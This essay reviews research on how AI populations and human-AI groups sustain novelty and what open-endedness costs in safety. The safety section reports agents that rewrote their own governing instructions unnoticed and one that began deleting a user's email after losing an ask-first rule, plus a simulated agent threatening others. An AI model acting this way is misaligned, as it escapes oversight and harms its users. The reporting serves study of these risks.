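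A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and altered the warriors. Each run started with one existing warrior, and the system evolved a second to beat it, then a third to beat both, and so on. Within each round, a quality-diversity archive kept the best warrior for each combination of memory use and number of parallel processes. Performance fell when the researchers replaced this archive with a single slot, so variety helped the search even though the only goal was to win.

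For comparison, Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones, using only one round. Together, these specialists beat or tied 283 of the 294. But a typical specialist beat or tied only 28%, so the set did well because its warriors were varied.

The researchers then ran the full arms race from 96 different starting warriors and tested the results against 317 human-written opponents. Warriors from later rounds beat or tied more of these opponents. Across the 96 runs, the warriors' results against each opponent also grew more alike, while their source code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to how mammals and insects evolved eyes separately. The convergence was weak and appeared only when they combined many runs. If the trend they fitted continued, complete convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds.

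Some of this convergence may reflect improvement, because the study described a warrior's behaviour by how well it did against each opponent. Two warriors that each beat a random 28% of opponents will get different results against about 40% of opponents (2 × 0.28 × 0.72 ≈ 0.40). If each beats a random 85%, their results will differ against only about 26%. Two excellent warriors can look alike by this measure while using different tactics. The same language model also wrote every warrior, which could have made the runs more alike than competition alone would.

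Warriors trained against up to ten earlier champions produced 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than those trained against only the latest one. AIs that kept complete records of their rivals might likewise lose some of the variety that cycles maintain, because old strategies couldn't surprise them.

Each run in this experiment had a single line of champions, and earlier champions never changed. The experiment therefore tests the effect of an arms race, but not what happens when many AIs adapt to one another at the same time and occupy different niches.

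### Artefacts that outlive their makers

*TerraLingua* does have many agents, starting each run with 20 on a shared 50-by-50 grid. Agents live for at most 100 steps and must find food. They can reproduce, share or steal energy, and leave artefacts, which are texts such as maps, rules or messages that later agents can read and edit. The researchers ran each setting five times for up to 3,000 steps, and used the AI Anthropologist to judge how novel each artefact was and trace which earlier ones it built on. The table compares four of the eight settings.

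| Setting | Average survival of population (steps) | Artefacts per agent | Highly novel artefacts | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with scarce food | 1,671 | 5.3 | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Agents can't see artefacts once made | 2,251 | 3.3 | 0.12% | 0.60 |
| Agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.6 | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Plentiful food and a longer memory | 419 | 3.7 | 1.06% | 0.63 |

The standard setting produced the deepest lineages of artefacts. In one run, greetings and offers of help led to a list of shared projects, then to rules for sharing energy, and later to a master plan that included maps of food. Agents told to be creative wrote a lot but neglected to find food and reproduce, so their populations soon died out. When food was plentiful, agents produced the largest share of highly novel artefacts but seldom built on them systematically. They were also more aggressive and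 territorial.

The deepest lineage in the standard setting averaged 175 generations of artefacts, compared with 102 where food was plentiful. The researchers take this as evidence that balanced pressure helps culture accumulate. But the standard populations lasted four times as long, and they added a generation roughly every 10 steps, compared with every 4 steps where food was plentiful. Their lineages may therefore be deeper mostly because the populations survived longer. Plentiful food may not be what shortened survival in the other setting, because agents there also had 20 steps of memory instead of one, and longer memory shortened survival even when food was scarce.

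However, the populations that lasted longest, those that couldn't see artefacts, had shallow lineages. This is partly built into the setting, since agents can hardly revise a text they can't read, but these populations' artefacts were also simpler and less novel. Competing AIs that kept all their discoveries secret might similarly keep reinventing the same things, while complete openness would make it easier for everyone to copy the winner.

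All the agents in these experiments ran on the same language model, whose internal settings never changed. The standard agents had different personality scores, which offspring inherited with mutations, but removing the scores left the average complexity of artefacts unchanged at 0.68. A population of nearly identical agents can therefore build up a shared culture, although most artefacts in these experiments added nothing new.

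Groups within a population also developed partly separate cultures. On average, 41% of the agents in an artefact's own community read it, compared with 6% of outsiders. Some of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers identified communities partly by which agents exchanged artefacts. They didn't test whether the cultures would keep diverging over longer runs, or whether one group's rules would eventually spread to the rest.

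## Which design conditions would sustain novelty, and what would they cost in safety?

Neither intelligence nor competition guarantees variety, so people who wanted an AI-dominated future to keep producing novelty would have to design for it. Artificial life experiments suggest several conditions to aim for, but most of these experiments used mindless programs in small worlds, so their results may not apply to AI systems, which can plan ahead.

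### How far do artificial life results transfer?

Only some findings from artificial life apply to AI. In most artificial worlds, variation comes from random copying errors in populations of a few hundred or a few thousand, and no organism can tell that a half-built structure will be useful later. An AI engineer can change twenty parts of a design at once, test it in a simulation and keep it away from rivals until it works. Still, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that artificial life has much to teach AI, because open-ended search has the same abstract core whether it uses evolution or modern training methods.

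| Finding from artificial life | Depends on blind variation? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Populations get stuck when every small change is harmful | Largely | A designer can make many changes at once |
| Chance eliminates small improvements | Largely | A designer can measure an improvement and keep it |
| New structures die out before they improve | Partly | A designer can protect them, but only after recognising their promise |
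| Adaptation finishes in an unchanging environment | No | Once the tasks are solved, there is nothing left to reward |
| One type takes over when all compete everywhere | No | A winner spreads in the same way however it arose |
| The substrate limits what can exist | No | Foresight finds the possible forms sooner but doesn't add any |

The Core War experiments are a partial test of this division, because a language model wrote the warriors and their behaviour still converged slightly.

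Foresight can also reduce variety, because a designer drops ideas that it expects to fail, whereas random mutation does not filter them out in advance. Suppose a strange idea would work, but any designer has a 95% chance of dismissing it. If 100 designers judge independently, the chance that at least one tries it is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99%. If all 100 share the same judgement, the chance is 5%. AI populations could be far larger than those in artificial life, but a million copies with identical judgement would still have only a 5% chance of trying the idea.

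### Many centres with limited contact

In Hash Chemistry, patterns grew larger when they competed only with others nearby, because regions could develop separately. Human groups show a similar effect on some problems. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews experiments in which densely connected groups did best on easy problems, where a good answer only has to spread. Sparsely connected groups did better on hard problems with many dead ends, and partly connected groups did better at inventions that combine separate lines of work.

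The history of Go suggests the same thing. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026), a review of mixed human and AI groups, describes a study of four centuries of recorded games. The variety of opening moves peaked in the early 1980s, then fell as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. The decline began long before AlphaGo, which had a modest and short-lived effect on openings. But a historical trend can't show that the merging of groups caused the decline.

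*Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled test with Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. The game has 720 items, and some need ingredients from distant branches, such as wool, which needs scissors and sheep. In some groups, all six agents saw everything the others did. In other groups, the agents worked in pairs and occasionally visited another pair for 50 steps. The groups with changing pairs discovered more, apparently because full contact led all the agents to explore the same branch.

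For agents running on the language model GPT-3.5, however, this advantage appeared only when the researchers made copying perfect by putting any item one agent made straight into its neighbours' inventories. When agents could only read about one another's discoveries, they were slow to copy them, and the two kinds of group did equally well. *TerraLingua* cites the study as showing that language-model groups innovate most when partly connected, but omits the perfect-copying condition. That condition could matter a great deal in future, because AIs that can exchange memories exactly would be much closer to perfect copiers than GPT-3.5 was.

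What the agents share may matter more than which agents are connected. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026) used the same game with ten simulated players and 150 steps. A language model wrote and revised programs that determined which discoveries each player received. The best program led to 37% more discoveries than the best standard network. Successful programs shared rare items, sent players warnings about combinations that had already failed, and sometimes kept specialised groups apart before connecting them.

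The researchers then kept the same timing and pattern of contact but chose the shared discoveries at random. Average discoveries under the top programs fell from 88 to 67, about the same as with no contact, so limited contact by itself added almost nothing in this game. The programs also helped groups they had not been designed for, including groups of language-model agents, which made 16% more discoveries with them than with the standard methods.

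These programs had access to what every player knew. In a real society, whoever ran such a program would have great power over which ideas spread, and a mistake in it would affect every centre at once. Colas and colleagues have not tested the programs on people. Separation can also fail to sustain novelty if isolated centres keep reinventing the same things or run nearly identical AI systems.

### Protection for immature ideas

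In Avida, the hardest task never evolved unless simpler tasks earned rewards too. Human inventions can also look unpromising at first. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that AI researchers took many years to recognise the potential of deep neural networks, and a field that had funded only the best performers each year might have abandoned them.

People don't reliably protect novelty by themselves. Youngblood and colleagues describe a study of 130,882 lineages on Artbreeder, a website where users remix AI-generated images. Users preferred to remix simpler and less novel images, although more novel images led to more popular remixes. The lineages drifted towards common themes.

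An unusual idea may need help only at the start. The same review describes an experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues in which one problem-solving strategy was so counterintuitive that only one person in 600 found it alone. When the founding generation included three trained AI agents, the strategy spread and then persisted through four all-human generations. But the strategy already worked well when it was introduced, so the result doesn't show how to protect an idea that still works badly. In the Genesis experiment, Sharma temporarily protected new types, but there were too few runs to show whether this helped.

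Protection can keep bad ideas going indefinitely, so it needs a time limit, but none of these studies shows how long that should be. It also creates a safety problem if projects sheltered from competition are sheltered from inspection too. An immature technology may be dangerous because its makers don't yet understand it.

### Archives that keep losing variants

Quality-diversity archives preserve designs that would lose an open contest, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did worse without its archive. The search by Colas and colleagues also kept every working program, whatever its score. To choose a parent, it drew a random number for each program from a distribution that favoured high scorers, then picked the program with the highest number. In a draw between only the best and worst programs in the archive, the worst would win about one time in 70, so low scorers had a small chance of becoming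 parents. All five searches beat every standard network, but the researchers didn't run one without the archive, so we can't tell how much the archive contributed.

Archives may matter more for AI than for people. In the storytelling experiments below, language models discarded most of the story they received, while people preserved it. A society of such models might lose good ideas through constant rewriting, even if nobody decided to reject them.

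However, an archive helps only if someone looks beyond familiar designs. The AI agents that replaced Picbreeder's users, for instance, kept returning to their favourites. A complete archive also preserves dangerous designs. If a centre rejects a design for a pathogen, future inventors may be better off without that stepping stone, but whoever deletes such designs must correctly judge which ones will never be useful.

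### Goals and evaluators that can be revised

Avida's programs ran out of rewarded tasks, and AI systems could face the same limit if one fixed evaluator judged their work. In collaborative coding experiments that Youngblood and colleagues review, AI raters gave inflated scores and preferred their own outputs. If most creators used the same model to propose and rank ideas, its preferences would shape which ideas people tried and which they kept.

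A shared evaluator can also change the people who rely on it. In another experiment in the review, researchers trained a neural network on judgements in which people chose one answer 53% of the time, and the network chose it 65% of the time. New participants who interacted with the network chose that answer 50% of the time at first and 61% later. A similar chain of only people did not amplify the bias. Revising an evaluator by asking its users what they want may therefore fail, because the evaluator has already influenced their answers.

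Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, proposes that the people affected by a model should say which differences matter to them. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. Unless the opening said otherwise, the nurse was usually a woman in a relationship with a man. A measure designed to look for this pattern would detect it even where counting different words or plots could miss it. Rios-Sialer calls the task of countering such patterns "xeno-reproduction" and invites other researchers to develop methods for it, so for now the proposal specifies the problem more than it provides a tested remedy. The usual quick fix, making a model choose its words more randomly, tends to add incoherence faster than novelty.

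The paper also collects evidence that the training meant to make models safe and helpful reduces the variety of their ideas and language. Some of that reduction is deliberate, such as when a model is trained not to suggest ways to poison a reservoir. But it is difficult to remove harmful outputs without also removing unusual, harmless ones.

### An environment that its inhabitants can extend

Populations in Chromaria stopped spreading when planted creatures could no longer create sites for others. Little Alchemy 2 has a similar limit, because its 720 items and their recipes never change. The results on partial connection are therefore evidence about searching a fixed space and don't show that any pattern of contact would enlarge the space.

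*TerraLingua* also argues that older artificial worlds stalled because their substrates were too thin. Its agents can leave behind texts with any content, so they can create rules and institutions the designers never listed, although the physical world of food, movement and energy stays fixed.

Agents that can extend their environment can also use this freedom to restrict one another. Late in one run, an agent left a text ordering "all beings" to report to a particular square and threatening those who refused. Over the next hundred or so steps, agents left other texts declaring independence and calling such mandates outdated. Then an agent left a text threatening to destroy any collaboration that lacked authorisation. The episode was a social innovation by the standards of that small world, but it was also an attempt to stop others from innovating.

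### Continued human contribution

In the DISHTINY experiment, some changes to the main lineage were useful only when a second lineage was present. People could have a similar effect in an AI society by responding to ideas differently than the machines do.

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) tested this with a story about a man named John who loses his key. Participants were arranged in a 5-by-5 grid. In each of 25 rounds, every participant chose a neighbour's story, rewrote it and passed it on. One network contained only people, one only GPT-4o, and one a mix of the two. The researchers measured diversity by how little the wording of the stories overlapped.

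The AI network started with the most varied stories, but its diversity fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 as many stories shifted towards space and dreams. The mixed network started with about as little diversity as the human one, then rose by 0.098 and finished the most varied. People tended to keep John and the key, while GPT-4o tended to replace them, so the mixed network combined continuity with new material.

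The 625 stories in each condition form a single network, so the sample is small. The mixed network's stories also had the lowest average creativity rating, 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the AI network. A larger study from the same group, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* (2026), used 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots. Mixed networks again had the highest diversity, but this time their creativity was also high. People in them also wrote substantially more varied stories than people who interacted only with other people.

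Most studies of homogenisation instead pool the work of people who never see one another's output. That design shows what happens when many people consult the same model, but not what happens as ideas pass back and forth. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, studied such exchanges in a game where players search for a hidden word and get a score for how close each guess is in meaning. Mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only AI. According to Youngblood and colleagues, the models settled on a single strategy in 99% of rounds when left alone, while people explored more broadly.

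It isn't clear how much of this benefit requires people. Networks that combined GPT and Claude also gained some diversity, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from mixing different kinds of participants. If people contribute mainly by preserving what came before, an archive or a more conservative AI might be able to do that instead. The case for keeping people involved would then depend more on what they value than on how much variety they add.

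### Could selection between groups keep people involved?

People may also choose to withdraw. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which some people use AI as a complement, taking its suggestions but doing the work themselves, and others use it as a substitute that does most of the work.

In each generation, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person, whose skill is *z*. Learners typically fall short by α, but their results vary by an amount that depends on β. If *N* people learn in the same way, the model's bell-like distribution of results gives these averages:

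Typical learner: *z* − α + 0.577β

Best learner: *z* − α + β(ln *N* + 0.577)

AI reduces both the shortfall and the variation. For example, suppose that α = 4, β = 1 and *N* = 100 without AI. Suppose also, as in one of the paper's examples, that complementary use reduces α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitution halves both.

| Use of AI | Average learner, relative to the previous best | Best learner, relative to the previous best |
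|---|---|---|
| None | −3.4 | +1.2 |
| Complement | −2.7 | +1.7 |
| Substitute | −1.7 | +0.6 |

Using AI as a substitute gives the best average result in any one generation, so people who copy successful neighbours will adopt it. But the next generation learns from the best person, and the best person improves almost three times as fast when people use AI as a complement. In the paper's simulation, populations that used AI this way overtook the others after 18 generations.

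Group selection can favour the slower strategy. Zhong and colleagues simulated 1,000 people in three groups, who mostly copied AI habits from members of their own group. This slowed the spread of substitution between groups, which gave the complementary group time to pull ahead, and others began to copy it. Without the group boundaries, substitution took over. In one example, complementary use spread when people kept 85% of their contacts inside the group, but in a wider set of runs with different settings, it spread reliably only above about 90%.

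Zhong and colleagues therefore recommend preserving the boundaries between organisations and training varied, specialised models. Nobody has checked their model against long-term data, and it assumes that AI reduces variation by a fixed amount. They acknowledge that people using AI might go through many more rounds of learning, which could offset the lost variation. Group selection also requires some groups to fall behind visibly. In the model, those groups copy the leaders, but real groups might go bankrupt or fight.

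### What open-endedness costs in safety

Ecoffet and colleagues explain the basic conflict by distinguishing what designers want, what their system rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. If evolution had had a designer who wanted intelligence, rewarding survival and reproduction would have been a very indirect way to get it. Humans then developed desires of their own, and now use birth control even though evolution rewards reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth came from humans escaping evolution's incentives in this way. AI safety researchers usually try to prevent such an escape, because an AI that escaped its designers' incentives might also stop caring about its designers.

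They also compare two imaginary societies. One lets scientists study anything and publish everything, so it makes rapid progress but also spreads new weapons. The other has a central agency that controls research and restricts communication, which is safer but stifles discovery. Limited contact between centres is a middle option that could slow the spread of both dangerous and useful discoveries.

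Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety checks on open-ended systems expire. Let h(A) be the harm that an artefact A would do, and M<sub>t</sub> what an observer knows at time *t*. The estimated risk is

R<sub>t</sub>(A) = E[h(A) | M<sub>t</sub>],

and the artefact passes if this is below some limit ε. A system whose products pass today may make something later that exceeds the limit, and the observer can't inspect that product in advance.

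Even very good inspectors would struggle to catch every dangerous artefact if a society never stopped making new ones. Suppose it makes a million new artefacts a year, one in 10,000 is dangerous, and inspectors catch 99.9% of the dangerous ones. They will miss about one every ten years. If artefacts also become less familiar over time, the inspectors' success rate will probably fall.

Letting a system revise its goals adds the risk that they will drift. Sheth and colleagues cite a report about OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. One agent scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and its user noticed only two weeks later. Another agent lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting its user's email. Neither agent was fully open-ended, but both cases show how a rule can disappear while the system keeps working.

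Having many centres creates a different problem, because systems that are safe separately can be harmful together. For example, two centres might each prefer to test a new technology slowly, but both may rush if each fears the other will finish first.

Novelty isn't necessarily dangerous, however. An observer may be unable to predict a novelist's next book and still be confident that it won't kill anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that failures of alignment don't follow from novelty and learnability alone. The danger depends on whether unpredictable products can have unlimited effects, so a design could limit those effects without restricting what the system produces.

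### Free variation within fixed rules

Designers could address the safety concerns by fixing a few rules permanently and letting everything else vary. Sheth and colleagues say that rules remove part of the space a system could explore, but that the system can remain open-ended in the rest. Whether this keeps novelty from reaching a plateau depends on the kind of rule.

Some rules limit novelty by listing what is allowed. An AI allowed to design only bridges, engines and medicines is like a Polyworld agent with its seven built-in actions. It might produce excellent work for a long time, but the rules would forbid it from making a new kind of thing.

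Rules that forbid particular things leave room for kinds of things that nobody has thought of, while a complete list of permitted things does not. Such rules can be fixed, as the laws of physics are, and life still arose from chemistry under those laws. But the same openness allows dangers that nobody has thought of, because a rule against known weapons won't cover a new one.

Sheth and colleagues also suggest limiting how far each new product may move from what is known to be safe. If people always measure from the same starting point, the permitted region never grows and novelty will eventually run out. Making each approved product the next starting point avoids this, but it allows gradual drift. A thousand small steps can lead a thousand times as far as one, even when each step passes the safety limit.

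They also suggest a complexity budget, a limit that would change over time and keep new products simple enough for people to understand. Novelty could then continue for as long as the overseers kept learning, but no faster than they learned. If human understanding has a limit, so does the novelty this framework allows, unless people trust AI to oversee products they can't understand themselves.

Rules about an invention's effects seem more promising than rules about which kinds of invention are allowed, because they can apply to inventions that nobody has described yet. A framework could cap any centre's share of resources, require experiments to be reversible, or ban anything that spreads without permission. Such rules don't guarantee novelty, though. In Genesis and the Petri Dish worlds, outside rules preserved activity and variety, but complexity still levelled off. The evidence therefore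 suggests that a stable framework can protect variety, but whether it can keep complexity rising remains untested.

### A federation of cities

Imagine a federation of 100 research cities under a short permanent charter. Each has its own people and its own AI systems, trained on different data. The cities report accidents and failed experiments to one another immediately, but exchange discoveries only once a year. Each city spends a tenth of its computing power on projects that don't have to succeed for five years. A shared library keeps abandoned designs, with the dangerous ones sealed. Each city chooses its own judges, some of them human, and may replace them. Anyone may found a new science, trade or institution. The charter only forbids cities to control more than 5% of the federation's computing power, release anything that copies itself beyond the city's borders, or turn away inspectors.

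Suppose one city develops a building material that grows and repairs itself. It is weaker than concrete, but the five-year rule keeps the project going. The city's judges eventually reject the material, and its design goes to the library. Ten years later, engineers in another city find the design there while looking for a way to seal leaking reservoirs. They make it work, and people start a new trade of tending living walls. The charter never mentioned building materials, so nobody had to amend it first.

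Meanwhile, some cities hand all their research to AI and do better at first. Discoveries and habits spread slowly, so cities where people still do part of the research have time to show whether they can overtake the all-AI cities. If they can't, other cities have no practical reason to copy them, and human contribution may survive only where people want it for its own sake.

The charter soon becomes hard to apply. Inspectors have to decide whether a wall that grows is copying itself, and the people who understand the material best profit from it. The successful city also gets richer. If its computing power grows by 10% a year while the other cities' stays constant, its share will rise from 1% to 5% in about 17 years, giving it a strong reason to challenge the cap.

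Somebody must be able to enforce the charter against that city, and perhaps against several cities acting together. An enforcer with that much power would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if it enforced only three rules. A mistake in the charter is permanent if nobody can amend it, but if a simple majority can, cities that have grown alike could vote to remove the protections for those that differ. Requiring the consent of 80 cities and a ten-year delay would prevent hasty changes, but it would also keep any rule that turned out to be dangerous in force for ten years.
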